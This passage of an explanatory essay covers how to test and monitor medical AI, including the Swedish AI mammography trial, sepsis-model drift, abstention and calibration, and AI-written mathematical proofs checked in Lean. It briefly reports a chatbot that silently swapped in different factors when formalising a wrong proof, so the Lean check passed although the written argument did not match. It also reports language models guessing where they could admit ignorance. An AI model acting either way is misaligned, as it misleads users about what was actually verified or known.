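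Here *n* has to be the number of cases in which the error could have happened. To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of cancers, a hospital needs to test it on 300 women with cancer and find that it misses none. If 0.5% of women screened have cancer, the hospital has to test about 60,000 women to include those 300.

With one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital would need roughly 475 cases to support "below 1%". The hospital should not drop the case the system got wrong, or fix the system and rerun it on the same cases, because a system adjusted to pass a particular test will pass it whatever its real error rate.

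The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If the system tends to be right or wrong about a patient as a whole, 300 X-rays from 30 patients may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases, and 30 cases without an error only support an error rate below 10%. Prompts that reword one another have the same problem. The test cases must also resemble the ones the system will meet, somebody must be able to recognise an error, and the system must stay the same after the test. If any of these assumptions fails, the calculation still produces a number, but it is no longer a valid upper limit on the error rate that patients will face.

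The limit is an upper bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it. A system with no errors in 300 cases has a limit of 1%, while one with 10 errors in 3,000 cases has an estimated rate of 0.33%. The first system isn't necessarily worse, because its true rate may be far lower than 1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later decisions out of caution can backfire, and recommends using everything already known about how likely the event is.

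### The Swedish mammography trial

The trial with the two radiologists who missed one cancer in four is the best test so far of AI in cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support, and later left 19 of them out of the analysis. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

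In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second could see the first one's decision. In the AI group, a deep-learning system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above the system also marked suspicious spots. They had instructions to recall the women with the top 1% of scores for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

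The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. These cancers are often more aggressive, and a higher rate would suggest that the AI method was missing more of them. The researchers decided beforehand that the AI method would count as "non-inferior", or acceptably close to the standard, if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. They calculated that they needed about 100,000 women to show this.

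At the standard group's rate, a 20% margin would allow about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women. The researchers weighed that risk against a large saving in radiologists' time. They also planned a safety check after 80,000 women, which required more than 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. The AI group had 6.1, so the trial continued. That minimum was low, though, because the standard group had 5.1 and a method that found 40% fewer cancers would have passed.

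*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
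| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with nearly the same rate of false alarms, even though no one explained the AI's scores.

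The interval cancer result is weaker than the headlines suggested. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper limit is just inside the 20% margin, so the trial gives good evidence that the AI method isn't much worse on this measure, but doesn't show whether it is better.

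It is also unclear what the extra detected cancers mean for the women. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had many more cancers to begin with. Most of the extra cancers would probably either have been found at a later screening or never have caused any trouble. Finding the first kind early may help, but women with the second kind had treatment they didn't need. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were "in situ", meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Detecting harmless cancers would also raise the sensitivity figure, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. If the AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening round.

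The trial compared two ways of organising radiologists' work and did not test AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. The trial also cannot separate the effects of the sorting, the marks and the instruction to recall the top 1%. The British study measured an AI's own decisions, but on stored images, so nobody had to act on those decisions.

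The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. A clinic with different machines and junior staff would have to test whether the result holds there. Many Swedish regions have started using the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### Errors that an average hides

Counting one score per stay, Tuttle and colleagues found that Epic's second sepsis model had an overall sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. The figures differ considerably by age.

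| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 54 | 445 | 550 |
| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 58.9% | 67.1% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 91.1% | 67.8% |

The model missed about two-thirds of the young patients with sepsis and raised false alarms for nearly a third of the old patients without it. A single cut-off probably explains much of this, because older patients tend to have higher scores whether or not they are about to develop sepsis. The differences by sex and race were much smaller.

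Only 54 young patients had sepsis, so the true sensitivity for that group could be from about 24% to 49%. Small groups are a problem even in huge studies. Kelly and colleagues studied nearly 116,000 women, but found only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity, too few to tell whether the AI did worse for them. They estimate that a proper test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. A hospital that can't get that many should say it doesn't know how well the system works for those patients. The Swedish trial can't show whether accuracy differs by race or ethnicity because it recorded neither.

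Rare but severe errors are even harder to find, and they barely affect an overall score. Suppose a dosing program makes a potentially fatal mistake once in 5,000 cases. A test of 1,000 cases would contain no such mistake 82% of the time. The hospital should therefore count severe errors separately and set a limit for them that is usually much stricter.

Testing can also deliberately include many cases in which a mistake would be deadly, such as premature babies or patients with failing kidneys. The results then need weighting before anyone quotes an overall error rate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that developers record each kind of failure they find and keep testing until the chance of meeting a new kind is low. A failure counts as new if the existing safeguards wouldn't deal with it. That seems a sensible stopping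 rule, but any kind of failure still undiscovered could be deadly, even if it is rare.

### After launch

A system that passed its test can get worse even if no one changes it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists causes such as changes in who the patients are, how doctors treat them, which machines the hospital uses and which diseases are going around.

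COVID-19 was an extreme case. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from Epic's first model in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

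Nobody had measured whether the model had become less accurate, and it may not have, since the remaining patients were sicker. But the staff had good reason to doubt that a tool built around ordinary sepsis suited the new patients, and they could see the problem within weeks.

Google's mammography system had similar trouble at a calmer time. Kelly and colleagues set its cut-off using British mammograms from around 2016 and ran it silently at two London screening services from late 2023. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the cut-off. The AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, but the rate at the second service was still more than five percentage points above the human rate, and the target was a gap of no more than two points. Newer scanners were one likely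 cause. In the earlier data, the system had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of women scanned on an older model by the same maker.

The researchers watched the recall rate because it was available immediately, whereas interval cancers take years to appear. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes more direct methods that raise an alarm when the error rate passes a threshold, but these require the correct answers, so they work better as periodic audits. A hospital needs both kinds of check, because a sudden change in how often a system flags people can reveal a problem early, but a system can also flag the wrong people without changing how many it flags.

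Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a hospital tests for a change every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing has changed. To reduce this risk, it can require stronger evidence at each check or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

An updated system needs to be tested again, even if its maker presents the update as an improvement. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared two versions of Transpara on the same mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the version used in the Swedish trial. It did no better on interval cancers, which radiologists had not found (44.5% against 45.0%). A hospital can run a new version silently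 beside the old one on its own patients before it switches.

The hospital should decide before launch what will make it suspend a system, because afterwards there will be pressure to wait for more data. The right thresholds depend on the harm at stake, but the rules might look like this.

| What staff notice | What they do |
|---|---|
| The share of patients flagged doubles and nobody knows why | Pause the system and investigate |
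| An audit finds more errors than the limit set before testing | Pause it until it passes a new test on recent cases |
| A single error of a kind the hospital had judged intolerable, such as a tenfold overdose | Pause it the same day |
| A new scanner, laboratory method or software version | Use the old procedure for the affected patients until a local test is done |
| Outcome data stop arriving | Pause it after a fixed period, because nobody can tell whether it still works |

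Somebody on duty needs the authority to pause the system without asking the vendor, and there must be another way to do the work while it is paused. In the Swedish trial, mammograms that the AI could not process went to two radiologists as before. A clinic that used the 44% saving to employ fewer radiologists might no longer have enough of them to read every mammogram this way, and would then be tempted to keep a failing system running.

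## Deciding which individual answers to accept

A hospital that knows a system is wrong 5% of the time doesn't know which answers are wrong. For some questions this hardly matters, because anyone can check the answer without knowing how the system found it. There were several cases of this in mathematics in 2026.

### An answer that takes minutes to check

The Jacobian conjecture is a long-standing problem in algebra about maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant is calculated from the map's derivatives. If it isn't zero at a point, the map sends different points close to that one to different places. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map sends any two different points to different places, however far apart they are, and another map of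 the same kind reverses it.

On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample. As Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) recount in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Alpöge gave credit to Akhil Mathew for prompting the question and to Claude Fable, an AI system, for work that led to this map:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

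Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which anyone can confirm with routine calculus. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, xy is −3/2, so the first coordinate of the result is

(−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

and the other two coordinates come to zero. Three points land in the same place, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions, and therefore in more than three. It remains open in two.

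The mathematician Terence Tao called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. He also thought that brute force would have been very unlikely to find such a map, because 1,299 coefficients in its Jacobian determinant have to cancel to zero.

The counterexample was just as valid before anyone had explained it. In Tao's explanation, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic, which accounts for the three points. Tao had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one of the later steps. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, could explain which terms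 appear in the formula but not their coefficients.

When a quick test can rule out a wrong answer, such as a wrong map, the system's record affects only how much time people waste. A system that was wrong 99 times out of 100 could still be useful.

### Proofs too long to check by hand

Most answers in research mathematics are long proofs, which are much harder to check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

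OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, but that fraction is not the model's error rate. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others, some of which needed repairs to their proofs, and that experts had not yet gone through most of the rest. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it judged significant enough. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve too. He expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he is most concerned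 about the proofs that no computer has checked, which make up more than half.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. If a Lean proof compiles without placeholders or extra assumptions, the formal statement at the top of the file follows from the axioms. Readers don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof or read the steps. Such checks are also becoming easier to get. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

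People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because no proof of a false statement should compile. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no numbers satisfy, the theorem becomes trivially true, and an AI can produce a valid but useless proof.

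The Xena Project recommends asking four questions about AI-written Lean code, which a small website also listed when it audited its own proofs.

| Question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the written one? | The code proves something weaker, or something else |
| Does the code compile? | An outsider may not have a computer powerful enough to find out |
| Does it use only the stated axioms? | An added assumption does the work that the proof should do |
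| Does a second checking program agree? | A bug in the first one lets a bad proof through |

The website Artificial Wasteland found in *The Footprint Moved* that six checking programs accepted all 26 of its proofs, but that 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the proofs established. OpenAI's manuscripts have a similar gap. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

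Checking a statement can itself be a lot of work. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To be sure the formal statement is right, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest part. He thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom had proved it, presumably because a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

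A Lean check also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to turn this argument into Lean, it returned a correct proof using the right factors, so the theorem passed even though the written argument was wrong.

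They found mismatches in a much more important proof too. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean check, and that the result covers fluids driven by an outside force, not the unforced version most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. In one step, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers can rely on the Lean version for the theorem itself, but they should separately check any step they borrow from the written proof.

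### Solving a problem and understanding it

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' rush to solve famous problems. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* adds that they think understanding takes time and depends on people working together, and that teachers set problems partly to develop students' skills.

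Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians can interpret AI proofs afterwards, even if it takes many of them. The work on the Jacobian counterexample partly supports him, since Tao published his account the day after the announcement. It is less clear that mathematicians will keep doing this when AI produces hundreds of proofs.

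The lack of an explanation matters a great deal to anyone who wants to understand, teach or extend a result. A mathematician working on the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture needs to know why the three-dimensional one fails. An explanation matters much less to someone who only needs to know whether a statement is true, such as an engineer whose method depends on it. The same person can have both purposes. A cardiologist may be content with an accurate warning about today's patient, but as a researcher she will want to know what is wrong with the heart.

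### Answers that cost something to check

A doctor usually can't check a diagnosis with a pen. She can order a scan or a biopsy, but these take time and may hurt the patient. Whether to check then depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong answer would do. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one and *k* the cost of a check that would catch the error, the check is worth making when

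(1 − *p*) × *L* > *k*.

If a needless operation does as much harm as 100 biopsies, the doctor should order a biopsy before operating unless the diagnosis is more than 99% likely to be right. If the treatment were a harmless cream, she might reasonably skip the biopsy at 80%. Checks also miss some errors, so they are less useful than this calculation suggests.

Checks of this kind tend to reveal only one type of error. Doctors biopsy the patients a system flags, so they find its false alarms but not the cancers it missed. A hospital can correct for this by following up some of the patients the system did not flag, using a harmless test if there is one.

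Some answers can be checked only later. If a system predicts that a patient will die within 90 days, the doctor will know within 90 days whether it was right. The result can then be added to the system's record, but it comes too late to help the doctor decide how to treat that patient. Sometimes the answer can never be checked. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a doctor who treats a patient because of a warning may never learn whether the patient would have become ill without treatment.

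Other decisions leave no time for any check, such as whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Anyone who relies on a system for these decisions can judge its answer only by its track record and any indication it gives of how likely the answer is to be correct.

### Letting the system pass on hard cases

Abstention means that a system declines to answer or passes the case to someone else. It is useful if the system's errors are concentrated among its least confident answers.

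Suppose a hospital uses a system that is 92% accurate on 1,000 cases, so it makes 80 errors. The hospital accepts the system's answers on the 800 cases with the highest confidence scores. The system is 97% accurate on those, which means 24 errors. The other 56 errors are in the remaining 200 cases, where the system is only 72% accurate. The hospital gives these 200 cases to people, who get 85% right and so make 30 errors.

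| | Cases | Errors if the system answers everything | Errors if people take the unsure cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the system is surest of | 800 | 24 | 24 |
| Cases it is least sure of | 200 | 56 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 54 |

Total errors fall by about a third, and people have to look at only a fifth of the cases.

The gain depends on the people who take the difficult cases. If they were right less than 72% of the time, it would be better to let the system answer everything. The 85% also has to come from a test on difficult cases, because a doctor who is 95% accurate on ordinary patients may do much worse on difficult ones. The doctor should preferably answer before seeing the system's answer, since people tend to accept a machine's output with too little checking, which researchers call automation bias.

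The system's confidence also has to be informative. If it referred 200 of 1,000 cases to people at random, it would make 64 errors on the 800 it kept, and people who were 85% accurate would make 30 on the rest. The total would be 94 errors, compared with 80 if the system answered every case.

The hospital doesn't have to pass on exactly a fifth of the cases. Suppose a person would be wrong about a case with probability *e*, and her time costs *h*. Letting the system answer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*, and passing the case on has an expected cost of *e* × *L* + *h*. The system should therefore answer when

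*p* > 1 − *e* − *h*/*L*.

If the person is wrong 15% of the time and her time costs 2% as much as an error, the system should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 83%. Higher stakes raise this threshold because her time costs less relative to an error, but it never exceeds 85%, which is her own accuracy. On this calculation, having a human decide whenever the stakes are very high, as many people would want, increases the expected harm in cases where the system is more likely than the person to be right, unless she can order further tests or her mistakes tend to be less serious.

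This rule requires calibration, because it uses the system's stated probability for each case. If a system assigns 90% probability to answers that are right only 75% of the time, the hospital will accept answers that a person would have improved on. Sorting the cases and keeping the top 800 works even if all the percentages are too high, as long as the system ranks the cases roughly in order of difficulty. But a hospital that picks the cut-off because it looks good on one set of cases should measure the 97% again on another set, since part of the first result will have been luck.

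A hospital can check a system's calibration by grouping its answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were correct. Of 200 answers given at 90% confidence, about 180 should be correct. If only 150 are, staff can treat "90%" as 75% until they retune the system. This correction may stop working when the patients or machines change, because a system can give wrong answers with the same stated confidence on cases unlike any in its training data.

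Abstention also requires enough staff to handle the cases the system passes on. If a new scanner makes the system unsure about 400 cases instead of 200, the staff who handled the 200 may rush the additional ones. In an emergency there may be nobody to pass a case to, so the hospital has to choose a safe default in advance.

### Language models that guess

A language model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate" for each model. This rate is how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance, among the questions it didn't answer correctly.

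If a model guesses wrongly on 60% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly and declines the rest, the share of its answers that are wrong depends on how many it answers correctly. A model that answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly would guess wrongly on 30 of the other 50, so 3% of its 980 answers would be wrong. A model that answers only 400 correctly would guess wrongly on 360 of the other 600, so 47% of its 760 answers would be wrong. A user who asks easy questions may rarely notice the guessing, but it will matter a lot on obscure ones, and the user often can't tell which questions are obscure.

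*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes hallucinations partly to the way developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and taking off three points for a wrong answer. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. In general, a threshold of *t* needs a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*).

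This is a sensible change, and a hospital can score its own tests the same way, with a penalty that reflects the harm a wrong answer would do. The penalty removes the reward for guessing, but a model that badly misjudges its chances of being right will still answer when it shouldn't. A model that declines too often is also a nuisance, and it could reach a very low guessing rate by answering almost nothing. So the hospital needs to know how many questions the model answers as well as how often those answers are right.

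### Whether operators can sense when a system is wrong

An experienced user can perhaps notice doubtful answers that a system's confidence score doesn't flag. Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera argue for something like this in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who knows from subtle cues what the animal is doing and is likely to do next. Training an operator partly means "getting to know" the system, including the signs that it is near its limits. They write mainly about the military but think the argument also applies to medicine.

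They recommend against using an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. They also treat judgement as a resource that runs out, so a commander should hand over tasks only if she would otherwise become too tired or overloaded to decide well. If she still has plenty of judgement left at the end of the day, they say, she delegated too much. That rule seems too strict. It would leave her with nothing in reserve for a surprise, and if the system makes fewer mistakes than she does, more people will die if she does the work herself until she is exhausted.

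The comparison with an animal handler is plausible for some systems. An operator may well learn that a model makes more errors on blurred images, or that a risk score that jumps every few minutes probably reflects a loose sensor. But Wood and Rebera's argument is philosophical, and they present no data on whether operators can predict a system's errors. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions give reason for doubt, because cues must accompany the errors and the operator must practise with prompt feedback about which answers were wrong.

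Some errors have no visible cue. For example, a program labelled an altered picture of a bus as an ostrich, though the picture looks normal to a person. Language models can also write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so an operator can learn very little about whether an answer is correct from its tone.

Feedback is often scarce too. An operator who sees 20 of the system's answers each working day, at the 97% accuracy from the example above, would see about three errors a week. If she found out about all of them, that might be enough to learn from. If she hears the outcome of only one case in ten, she will learn of about one error every three weeks, perhaps long after she has forgotten the case. An error that happens once in 5,000 cases would come up about once a year, so she could work for a decade without learning to recognize the mistakes that matter most.

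Feedback can also mislead her. If she overrides the system and treats a patient who then recovers, she can't tell whether the patient would have recovered anyway. An officer who approves a target may never learn who was there. Updates are another problem because, as Wood and Rebera themselves point out, developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone can fully review the old version. A handler's knowledge of a dog stays useful for years, but an operator's knowledge of a system may be outdated after an update, even if the screen looks the same.

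Training can supply some of the missing feedback. An instructor can show operators a few hundred old cases with known outcomes, including far more of the system's errors than they would normally see, and tell them the right answer after each one. Operators would then see years' worth of errors in a few days. The training has to be repeated after the system is updated, and operators need to know that errors are much rarer in real work, or they will doubt too many correct answers.

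A hospital can test whether an operator can sense which answers are wrong by having her mark the ones she doubts before anyone knows the outcomes. Suppose she doubts 50 of the 800 answers that the system kept, and those 50 include 12 of its 24 errors. Then 24% of the answers she doubted were wrong, against 1.6% of the rest, so the answers she doubts are well worth checking. If her 50 included only two of the errors, she did barely better than chance, since a random 50 would include 1.5 errors on average.

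## Choosing between an opaque model and a readable one

A hospital that wants to predict which patients will get worse can often choose between an opaque model and a readable one. Doctors can follow how the readable model reaches its answers, but the opaque model may be more accurate when tested. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much accuracy, if any, a hospital should give up for a readable model.

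### The argument for accuracy

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should usually put accuracy first. People expect experts to explain themselves, and structural engineers can, because they know enough about loads and materials to calculate whether a bridge will hold. London thinks medicine rarely has this kind of knowledge.

1. In medicine, the results of careful trials are often more secure than the theories meant to explain them.
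2. Much of doctors' own judgement is opaque too.
3. A less accurate model misses more illness or leads to more needless tests and treatment.
4. So a general preference for simpler models costs lives, unless there is good evidence that patients gain something in return.

To support the first premise, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't sure why it works. Aristotle noticed that experienced practitioners without a theory can get better results than people who know only the theory. For example, someone who knows that chicken is healthy can give more useful advice than someone who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean.

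Theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and only a series of trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

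The second premise is about ordinary practice. Patients often differ from the people in trials, so a doctor has to judge how someone's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment. She may not be able to say what she based that judgement on, and an equally qualified colleague might disagree.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, respond to London's charge that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice". They mention a study of citizens' juries that gives London's view some support, since participants were less inclined to value explanations over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

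The first two premises seem right, and they show that a hospital can sometimes be justified in using something nobody can explain, since a ban would have ruled out aspirin. But they don't favour opaque models over readable ones. A readable model also learns from data. It isn't a medical theory, and a hospital can put it through the same trials. The comparison with aspirin is also limited, because a new scanner can change how well a model works, while an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital.

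The third premise assumes that the accuracy figure measures what matters to patients. A well-known case from the 1990s shows how that can fail.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a readable method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The researchers still chose logistic regression because they decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

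They had also tried a system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to treat at home, it would have sent home people who urgently needed care.

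The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, since it was in the data. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients. They worried more about patterns they hadn't found. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have known. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see its weight for asthma and change it.

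Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up points:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of features,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each f is a curve that the model learns from the data and a doctor can look at. For example, a patient with a 10% risk of death has log-odds of about −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which brings the total to −1.2 or more, or a risk of at least 23%.

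They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for each model. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small models and are opaque.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Curves for single features | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
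| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that the old networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset. That would put them roughly level with the best readable model.

The new model found the asthma pattern again. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original researchers hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor can remove or redraw any of these curves. The heart rate curve also revealed that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently the hospitals had treated everyone in that range as normal and entered a zero.

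### An accurate answer to a different question

London replies that a model with the asthma pattern needn't be biased. It would correctly estimate who is likely to die if doctors treat everyone as they usually do, and a hospital could use it to find patients for whom the usual care isn't enough. The researchers wanted to know who would die without hospital care, which they couldn't determine from their data. If the records had included enough detail about treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. London concludes that hospitals should work out which question they can answer with their data, test the system on that question, and use it only for that.

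That explains well what went wrong, but somebody first has to notice that the data don't fit the question. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have shown the mismatch, because the patients held back for testing had received the same kind of care. Removing the asthma curve would probably lower the model's AUC on those patients, although it would make the model safer for deciding whom to send home. A thoughtful doctor might have predicted the problem with asthma, but the original researchers had missed similar patterns for lung disease and chest pain, which people found by reading a model.

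The case doesn't prove that the hospital has to use the readable model on patients, though. The asthma rule came from one system and served as a warning about another. A hospital could likewise train a readable model to look for problems in its data, fix any it finds, and then deploy an opaque model. This check would miss any dangerous pattern that only the opaque model had learned.

Editing a readable model also involves guesswork. If a doctor deletes the asthma curve, the model treats asthma as harmless. If she raises the curve instead, she can't determine from the data how far to raise it. If she deletes the chest-pain curve because it looks wrong, she is trusting a plausible theory, as the mastectomy surgeons did.

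In the slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) imagines a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, and says it isn't safe to use until a human expert has understood and edited it. This advice is sensible when a model learns from past treatment and then helps decide future treatment. It is less convincing for a system that looks for cancer in mammograms, because a biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot is cancer, and researchers can test the system in a randomised trial.

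### Whether readable models are less accurate

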